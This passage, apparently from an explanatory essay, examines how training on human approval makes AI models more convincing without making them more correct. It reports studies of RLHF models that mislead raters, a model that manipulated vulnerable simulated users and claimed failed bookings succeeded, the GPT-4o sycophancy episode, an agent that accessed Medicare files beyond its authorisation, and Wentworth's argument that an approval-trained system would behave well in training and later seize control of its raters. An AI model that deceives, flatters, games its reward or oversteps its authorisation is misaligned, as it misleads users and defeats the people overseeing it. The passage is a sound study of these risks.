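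In simple simulations, training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training failed. It failed in the fourth, where silence in the log was equally likely to mean a skip or a hidden failure. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater would value each kind of success if he could tell them apart. He would need to see the commands as well as the log.

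## Have models trained on human approval become more convincing rather than more correct?

The rater in the CUDA example is imaginary and reasons better than most people do. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 45 hired raters who worked under a time limit. The experiment tested whether ordinary RLHF, with nobody trying to make a model deceptive, leads people to believe the model's answers more often without making more of them true.

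### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, reading comprehension, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

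Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the arguments. They had three minutes for each, with the passage in front of them. At 250 words a minute, someone could read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in that time. Ten students of computing or electronics rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, dropped recruits who did badly in practice, and didn't tell raters whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

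There were three training set-ups, each with a different reward:

- General (reading): a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.
- Task-specific (reading): a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments like these.
- Two tests (programming): a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, and simple ones. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63).

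After training, correctness had barely moved in any of the three, but raters approved more of the answers and made more mistakes:

| | Reading, general | Reading, task-specific | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

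In programming, the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and raters' error rate by 14.4. About as many programs were correct as before, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. In the task-specific reading set-up, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

Raters used the full three minutes for arguments from both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters in each set-up made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people either. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

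### How the wrong answers improved

Before training, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers. It might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence sounded relevant and the model defended the same option throughout. In one case, it made up statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

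After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which the trained model's wrong programs often passed. This is a natural result of rewarding a model for passing two easy tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and was organised clearly enough for a rater to find the mistake easily. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

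*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar shift in a marketplace experiment, where an AI assistant advises people on what to buy. The researchers estimated how much each of four misleading tactics worsened the buyers' decisions. One was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, so a buyer can't catch it by checking whether each statement is true. Before RLHF, paltering did about as much harm as unverified claims. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague "weasel words" became less misleading.

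To test whether the flawed rewards were the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correct ones. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness now rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the increase in wrongly accepted answers was much smaller. The reading model got better at choosing answers but no better at arguing for them, so raters often said they were unsure. The flawed rewards must have caused most of the effect, but the control run can't show whether the flaw came from human judgement or from something peculiar to the experiment.

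### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this work but found serious problems when they read its code, as they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they couldn't check an argument against it. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The model in training saw only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. The critics had GPT-4o assess these shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough to settle the question. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

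The original model's accuracy was about 50% both before and after training, roughly what guessing between two options would achieve. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, training can improve little except how the argument sounds.

The critics then reran the general reading set-up with three changes: they gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the models the full passage.

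Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters work with limited information too. The reply has some merit, since nobody can read much of a passage in three minutes. But a rater with the passage on screen can at least look for a quotation, and the reward model had nothing to search. The original paper also doesn't mention that the passages were shortened. The reading results now look like weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

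Rewarding right answers did raise accuracy in the control run, however, which counts against the critics' argument. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from their wording.

The critics also didn't repeat the part with human raters, so their experiment can't rule out that a model that is right 72% of the time argues more persuasively for its wrong answers. They did little with the programming task, though they found that the original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A limit that tight could encourage dense, unreadable programs. Still, the programming reward did run the programs, and it copied how the raters checked them. That makes the programming result the most believable of the three, even with only ten raters.

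All of these models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and are now old. A stronger model finds the right answer more often, which brings approval and correctness closer together, but it can also be more convincing when it is wrong. The experiments can't show which effect is larger. The researchers also didn't vary the time limit. More time would probably help raters with questions about a story, since they can find the answer in the text, but it would help less with questions they lack the knowledge to check.

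### Pictures with too much contrast

A faulty reward model can also spoil pictures, where the damage is easier to see. In *Step Back to Move Forward*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the image generator FLUX.1-dev when an existing method trains it towards a high preference score. They used two scores, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, each from a different reward model.

Training on HPSv2.1 produced pictures with strange lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much contrast. Training on PickScore produced dark pictures full of fine texture, with blurry outlines. These changes look more like quirks of the two scoring models than reflections of what people like. Both scores are supposed to represent human taste, so if the changes reflected it, they should have been roughly the same.

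Results on other measures were mixed. After the model was trained on HPSv2.1, its images matched their written descriptions less well by one automatic measure (0.362, down from 0.388), but two other preference scores rose. After it was trained on PickScore, one of those two scores fell.

Wu and colleagues developed a rival training method. In 360 comparisons, people preferred its pictures to the older method's about 68% of the time for their looks and 73% for how well they matched the description. The new method's pictures also had the higher average on whichever score was used in training, so the result doesn't show that people reject high-scoring pictures. People didn't compare either method's pictures with the original generator's, so some of them may have liked the extra contrast.

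### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters have instructions and usually no personal stake in the answer. Chatbot users often have a stake, and companies can collect their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free. Chandna and colleagues think this difference matters. They doubt Wen's evidence about paid raters but accept that training on users' reactions has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

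Carroll had helped to lead an earlier experiment on this, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with these users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was then trained on the results. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

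The model behaved almost entirely well at first. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users to do harmful things they already wanted to do and agreed with even the most extreme political views. When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip. This resembles the CUDA example because the user could see the model's message but not the error.

Every simulated user in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers therefore split users into two groups. Most rewarded sound advice, while a minority, whose background descriptions suggested they were dependent and easily led, still rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly.

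A developer who checked a hundred random conversations would find about two of these users. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped only in some settings and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed, and their descriptions made their vulnerability obvious. Real people may give fewer clues, or may resent being urged on. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real users.

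### The GPT-4o update

A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models by rewarding several things, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

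The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response than to the testers' unease, and released the update.

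On Friday 25 April OpenAI completed the release, which it now calls "the wrong call". The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The expert testers had noticed a problem that user feedback didn't show, but "slightly off" gave the company little information to act on. This case is also famous because the testers turned out to be right. Companies rarely publish an explanation when testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine, so one episode can't show how often a company should overrule its users.

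The public's judgement also changed. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it decided to withdraw the update. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A person may enjoy a flattering reply and still not want an adviser who always flatters. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with bad advice they never recognise as bad.

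The episode is strong evidence that a worse model can pass a test of what users like. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the problem is weaker, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, gives no figures, and doesn't describe a version of the update without that reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the model's answers became less accurate.

### Is the problem shrinking?

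Developers now try to reduce sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 describes a reward aimed at reducing it.

Anthropic's figures suggest some progress in reducing sycophancy, which the company defines as excessive praise, agreement or apology that nobody asked for. An automated audit scores it from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60, about a fifth closer to a perfect score. Each model was tested about 4,000 times, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but this is a company's audit of its own products, and it compares only two neighbouring versions.

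A low average can also hide rare but serious failures. If 2% of conversations scored 9 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.16, which looks excellent, but the model could be treating one user in fifty as badly as Williams's model did.

This definition seems to leave out other kinds of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in ways ranging from simple disagreement to citing a source. The second measures how often it echoes the user's opinions, and the third how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. *SPINE* (2026) tests models under sustained pressure over many turns, since a model that withstands one objection may give in to the fifth. A model that rarely offers unprompted praise could still do badly on any of these tests.

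*Don't Blame The Preferences* also applies its tests at successive stages of training, which is the right way to find out how much of the problem comes from preference data. Some of it may come from other training goals. An April 2026 paper in *Nature*, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites, reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Many users want warmth, so a developer could remove the thumbs-up reward, still train for warmth, and end up with a model that flatters users.

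## Will people notice and fix failures that ratings do not show?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because people noticed the flattery. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks many faults last for years because the people who live with them never notice. His example, in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), is an air conditioner.

Wentworth searched Amazon for air conditioners and sorted them by customer rating. The first new one on the list, leaving out evaporative coolers, had 4.7 stars, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star. It was a portable unit with a single hose running to the window. He thought the single hose was a serious mistake.

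The machine draws in air from the room and splits it into two streams. It pumps heat from one stream to the other, blows the cooled air back into the room and sends the heated air out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks in through gaps around the house to replace the air that was sent out. Engineers call this *infiltration*. A two-hose machine avoids it by drawing in outdoor air through one hose and blowing it back out through the other, so indoor and outdoor air never mix.

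Buyers can feel the cold air in front of the machine, but few would blame it for a hot bedroom down the hall. None of the reviews Wentworth read, even the one-star ones, mentioned the leak. He accepted that the machine cools a room overall, but he thought buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood the problem. The loss is close to a credence quality, because buyers never feel how the same room would be with two hoses.

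### One argument against many happy customers

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, thought Wentworth was exaggerating. The exhaust is much hotter than the outdoor air, so the air that leaves carries away more heat than its replacement brings in. He estimated the share of cooling lost as

(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

where each term is a temperature. If it is 85°F outdoors, 70°F in the room and 130°F at the exhaust, the loss is 15/60, or a quarter. Christiano put the typical loss at 25–30%, and thought many people would accept that for a machine that is easier to set up. Wirecutter, a product-testing site, had compared both kinds and chosen a one-hose machine as its budget pick. Wentworth replied that it had measured temperatures only three and six feet from each machine, where a leak elsewhere would hardly register.

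Christiano also objected that Wentworth had trusted a clever argument that clashed with what many people reported, without looking into the clash. Wentworth answered that there was no clash, because he had argued that buyers won't notice the fault and so would expect good reviews. That is logically sound, but it also means that good reviews can't count against his argument.

He did say that a report of the machine cooling even the far corners of a house would count. One commenter who owned the same model came close to providing one, reporting that it had cooled their whole flat by about 10°C in a heatwave of 39–40°C. Another said that the cool air from their one-hose machine never got beyond the room it was in.

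Sales figures don't settle the question either. A commenter found that 3 of the 694 hose-type models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market gives people what they need. But if buyers can't see what a second hose does for them, shops would also stock very few two-hose machines.

The official American ratings already take infiltration into account, as Christiano pointed out, but Wentworth looked up the method and found that 80% of the weight goes to a day when it is 83°F outdoors and 80°F indoors. With only a 3°F difference, the air leaking in does almost no harm. The other 20% goes to a day when it is 95°F outdoors. With Christiano's formula and an exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 6% on the first day and 30% on the second, for a weighted average of 11%. Christiano agreed that the rating overrated one-hose machines, though he found the method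 basically reasonable.

The rating supports Wentworth's view that a shopper can read the label carefully and still underestimate the problem. But the officials who designed the rating had discussed infiltration at length with manufacturers, who wanted to leave it out, and electricity companies, who wanted to include it. The experts had seen the fault, and one-hose machines stayed on sale anyway. Wentworth said his example was about faults that ordinary buyers miss, and that we should infer from it that experts miss other faults, but the air conditioner alone can't support that inference.

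### A cardboard hose

Wentworth owned a one-hose machine, so he made a second hose out of cardboard. In *Preregistration* (2022) he published his plan and both men's predictions before the test, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. They agreed to measure how much cooler the room was than the outdoors once its temperature had settled. Wentworth was about 90% confident that a second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano predicted an increase of 33–43%, which follows from his estimate of the cooling lost. If a machine loses 25% of its cooling, eliminating that loss increases cooling by about 33% (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33).

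*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives the measurements. The table also includes two ways of allowing for a control run, in which the machine was off:

| Measure of cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Agreed measure, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Agreed measure minus the control's 13.1°F, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
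| Agreed measure minus the control's 13.1°F, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Room temperature compared with the control, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

On the agreed measure, both men were wrong. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because the rooms next door were cool or because the building was slow to warm up. So about 13 of the 19 degrees in the one-hose test on high fan did not come from the machine. Including those 13 degrees in both the one-hose and two-hose totals makes the second hose look less useful than it was.

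Wentworth preferred the comparison in the last row, which he hadn't planned. The room was at 68.9°F with the machine off, 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two, so the second hose seems to double the cooling. But he ran the control in the evening, when it was 82°F outdoors, and the other two runs when it was 85–86°F. The cooler evening probably lowered the room's temperature in the control, which would make both cooling figures too small and exaggerate the ratio between them.

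Subtracting the control's difference between indoors and outdoors, as in the third and fourth rows, corrects for this, but is accurate only if the room follows the outdoor temperature immediately. One commenter said that a building takes about a day to respond. The true gain on high fan may therefore be between 63% and 96%, though heat left over from one run could also have affected the next. On low fan, the corrected gain is 28%, slightly less than Christiano predicted.

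The test supports the claim that a second hose helps this machine noticeably, at least on high fan. It is too rough to show a twofold gain, and it covers one machine in one room. Wentworth told readers to be suspicious of an analysis he chose after seeing the data.

Christiano thought the effect had been "too hard to measure", but the discussion still changed his estimate. The exhaust of Wentworth's machine was at about 100°F, much cooler than the 130°F Christiano had assumed, which roughly doubled the estimated loss. A commenter with experience in energy efficiency pointed out two things that both men had missed. When a machine blows air out of a house, less air leaks out elsewhere, so extra outdoor air has to replace only about half of the exhaust, which halved the estimate. But outdoor air is often humid, and drying it takes energy, which raised the estimate by about half. Christiano ended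 up at about 40%, and a reply that seems to be Wentworth's endorsed his summary. With a loss of 40%, a two-hose machine would cool about two-thirds more than a one-hose machine.

Christiano noticed that the commenter "who knew what they were talking about" had just one upvote. The forum's readers had rated confident arguments between two well-known researchers above the comment that corrected them both.

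It is still unclear how many buyers are making a mistake. Wentworth found hoses for about $20 and thought a second one was obviously worth adding to a $300–500 machine. A commenter who cited engineering experience replied that a machine properly designed for two hoses would probably cost much more than $20 extra. One buyer knew about the leak but chose a single-hose machine anyway, because it was cheaper and had to be moved every day. The same buyer added that a second hose needs another fan, more internal ducting and more space in the window. In the test, one hose cooled the room to about 66°F, which is colder than many people like. If the purpose is a comfortable room, the extra cooling had little merit that day, but it would have had much more in a hot attic flat.

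Two careful people agreed in advance on how to measure which machine cooled better, but their measure mostly captured something else, even though a thermometer should have been enough to answer the question. Wentworth took this as further evidence that the measures people choose usually fail, especially at the first attempt. It also shows a hidden problem being found quickly, because he had thought to take readings with the machine off.

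### Does more time reveal hidden faults?

"Takeoff" in Wentworth's title means the period when AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many people hope that if this takes years, developers will be able to notice and fix problems along the way. Wentworth thinks that buyers who haven't connected the hot bedroom with the hose after six months probably never will. He expects a very capable system trained on human judgements to produce a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it.

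Wentworth admitted that he picked the air conditioner because it suited his argument. Even if he was right about it, the example shows that unnoticed faults exist but is weak evidence that they are common. The poor match between star ratings and laboratory tests is better evidence of that, though most faults in consumer products are far from disastrous.

When a commenter argued that more time must help, Wentworth replied with a simple model. Suppose a group of people could eventually find 80% of a system's problems, but would never think to ask about the other 20%. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, half of the rest in the next two weeks, half of what remains in the next four, and so on. They have found 70% of all the problems after 7 weeks, and about 79% after 127 weeks. More time will never lead them to the other 20%, so it won't save them if even one of those problems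 is fatal.

The commenter answered that none of the problems the group can't find may be fatal, in which case extra time could decide whether it succeeds. Wentworth said it would be a miracle if the number of fatal ones were exactly zero. How unlikely that is depends on how many potentially fatal faults there are and how likely each is to be unfindable, which nobody knows. If a system has ten such faults, and each independently has a 20% chance of being unfindable, the chance that the group can find them all is about 11%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 90%.

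The model also assumes that the group never learns to ask new questions, but in the air conditioner debate, someone with the right background joined and corrected both sides. Wentworth doesn't think people are helpless either, but he would put the effort into understanding how systems work inside, because watching their behaviour longer won't reveal faults that nobody recognises.

Christiano describes a similar danger in the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) summarises it as a world in which all the measures look excellent while the reality underneath is awful or hollow. Reported crime might fall, for example, without any fall in actual crime. So Christiano doesn't assume that people will notice every failure in time. He is more hopeful that researchers can deliberately produce such failures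 in the laboratory and find out which remedies work.

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 provide a little evidence about how quickly a company notices failures. In August it learned that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, had accessed files from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, about two months earlier, in June. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Both cases involved actions that people can recognise as violations, which is easier than recognising slightly bad advice. Such cases also cannot show how many failures remain undiscovered.

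### Why would biased ratings be dangerous?

Most of the hidden faults so far waste money or give people worse advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, argues that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system that perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. In a dialogue with Wentworth, Eli Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be so dangerous.

Wentworth agrees that a slight error everywhere would be harmless, but he worries about situations in which ratings are wildly wrong. A reader of the dialogue gives an example. If you ask people how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia, most will say that no amount is too much, and a powerful system that acted on that answer would spend everything on one child.

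Wentworth's main argument is that we should expect a system trained on people's approval to end up pursuing approval itself, because it gets more reward by following approval whenever that differs from what people want. Once it has enough power, it could get perfect ratings by controlling the raters or what they see.

Tyre objects that people would punish any attempt to harm them during training, so the system should learn not to. Wentworth replies that a system that understood its training would behave well during training because people were rating it, but that afterwards the same concern for ratings would lead it to take control of the people who give them.

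To seize control of its ratings, a system has to understand how people rate it, care about the rating more than anything else, and be able to interfere with it. Tyre doubts that a system would care about the rating that much, because it may learn simple habits, such as not hurting people, before it understands the rating process. Wentworth thinks such habits would matter less in more general systems. The experiments with simulated users support only an early step in his argument. Small models learned to give harmful advice to the users who rewarded it, but they didn't try to seize control of anyone's ratings.

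Other commenters questioned whether optimising hard for a flawed rating must destroy what people value. Kwa and his colleagues proved that this depends on how common enormous errors are and whether they are independent of merit. Tyre and Wentworth agreed that the danger would largely disappear if raters knew everything, but real raters don't, so they have to rely on checking.

### Is it easier to check work than to do it?

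In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreement with Christiano to a single belief. His best guess is that Christiano thinks it is generally easy to check whether a solution works. If so, people can hand difficult work to AI, including AI safety research, and inspect the results. Wentworth believes that most of the objects in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he couldn't see when he bought them. For instance, his neck sometimes gets sore at his desk, and it takes him a while to work out that the position of his chair and screen is causing it.

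One reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* said that it described Christiano's views inaccurately. Another said that it confused "checking is easy" with "checking is easier than doing". A person can tell whether a chair is comfortable much more easily than he could build one, so he gains by buying it even if it has flaws he will never discover. Wentworth answered that in AI, a single property that people can't check is enough for disaster if their survival depends on it.

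Checking work can be much easier than doing it and still not be reliable enough when one missed flaw could be fatal. Suppose a reviewer can check in an hour what would take him a week to do, and he misses one serious flaw in twenty. If one piece of work in ten has such a flaw, he will accept a flawed piece about once in every 200 he reviews. That is a very good record if he is inspecting chairs. But if a single accepted flaw is fatal, the chance of disaster within 200 pieces is about 63%.

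The belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes partly from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less effort than solving one. Wentworth points out that NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions, by definition. He couldn't write a test for which fridge would serve him best over the years, because he can't specify exactly what he values. If he hired someone to write software, describing what he wanted precisely enough for a computer to verify could take as much work as writing the software.

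One commenter added that a person doing the work himself can stick to methods he understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever he is given. Another replied that a good reviewer can reject anything he can't follow or ask for a simpler version. But that doesn't help when the reviewer feels sure and is wrong. Confident chatbot answers had this effect on raters, and clear presentation would encourage it too.

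Checking also involves two jobs: finding a fault, which requires someone to suspect it, and confirming it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Jan Leike says that it is much easier to confirm a bug in a program once someone has pointed it out than to find it yourself. Similarly, Wentworth could explain infiltration in a few sentences, but none of the reviews he read had mentioned it.

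Work is even harder to check when the system that produced it was trained to pass the check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a checker needs to be accurate, use few resources and remain accurate against a system trained to get past it. It says such checkers exist only for formal matters such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Even running a program is only as good a check as the tests chosen for it, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed.

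Christiano's hope of handing over safety research depends on how well anyone can check research. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI systems that do scientific work, concludes that they are better at producing something that looks like research than at establishing whether it is sound. Their ideas can seem original but lose more of their promise than people's ideas do when tested. Their reviews of papers can be coherent but miss a decisive flaw. This evidence is about AI checkers, so it doesn't show that human specialists would miss the same flaws, but specialists have limited time.

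That limit matters more as AI produces more work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes people tediously checking coding agents' output by hand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Each decision is more reliable, but the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. Inspectors are also especially likely to miss rare faults, so work can become harder to check as it improves. AI checkers would relieve the shortage of time, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if they share the blind spots of the systems they check, more work will seem verified while more errors get through.

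## When is pleasing the user the right aim?

Some answers may have no fault for a checker to find. Lambert contrasts his two poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. Suppose a parent wants a goldfish poem for a birthday card and picks the one in couplets. A poet might get more out of the other poem but, as in Levinson's problem, it is unclear why that should matter to the parent. It is hard to name any fact the parent has missed. The same is true of many choices about tone, such as whether a chatbot should be chatty or brief.

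Tastes also vary, as the general readers' disagreements about prose showed, and a chatbot can write differently for each person. If it wrote for everyone in the style experts like best, many users would enjoy its writing less, and it isn't clear who would gain.

Overriding users is also paternalistic. If a company decides that its users want the wrong thing, someone has to choose another standard. Experts often disagree, and companies have their own interests. Users know things about their lives that neither experts nor companies know, and they live with the result. If a company is wrong about what is good for people, it can repeat the mistake with hundreds of millions of them, while a user's bad choice may harm only that user.

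These are strong reasons to start from what people choose. They are weaker when a person later disagrees with their own choice, because overruling it doesn't have to mean imposing someone else's standard.

### Eating the whole bowl

The owners of a website can make users worse off even if they only want to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

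In their model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive: if the current item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. System 2 plans ahead and decides whether to visit the site at all. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
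- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two stages. At first system 2 is interested and gains v − W per item. Then it has had enough, but the user continues for as long as system 1 does, losing W per item. On average,

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

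benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Here is what happens as p rises when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Owners who measured only visit length would think they were improving the site until people suddenly quit. They also couldn't tell why visits had grown from 10 items to 14. The benefit would have risen from 10 to 14 if more interesting content had raised q, but fallen to 6 if more moreish content had raised p.

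Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p. The benefit then rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when the average visit is 12 items long, and falls to zero when the average reaches 29 or 30 items. This rise and fall would occur even if the owners predicted every click correctly, unlike the one that Gao and colleagues measured.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. Someone who thinks choices reveal what people really want could object that enjoying a silly video is worth something even if the viewer had planned to go to bed. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume people know themselves well enough to avoid a site that would leave them worse off overall. People who underestimate how long they will stay could lose more than the table suggests.

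### What Twitter users said they wanted

To find out how far engagement and preference differ, researchers have to ask people what they prefer as well as watch what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did both in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They studied Twitter (now X), which ranked tweets by predicting what each user would reply to, share or linger over.

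A user who sees many angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry people. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many critics had blamed its recommendations. Milli and colleagues therefore collected, for each of 806 users in February 2023, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

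The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. So for politics, the ranking held people's attention with tweets they said they wanted less. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the ranked ones, so engagement does carry some information about what people want.

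Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user had said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulated feed also had fewer tweets from the user's opponents. People may want a one-sided feed even when they stop to think about it, so asking them what they want doesn't remove every difference between appeal and merit.

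Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply, the feed didn't become more one-sided, and it matched users' answers just as well as before.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the idea on a larger sample of 6,488 people. They built systems that based recommendations on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to say their time had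 been well spent. This is good evidence against relying on clicks alone, though feeling better off may not last.

### What else could a system aim at?

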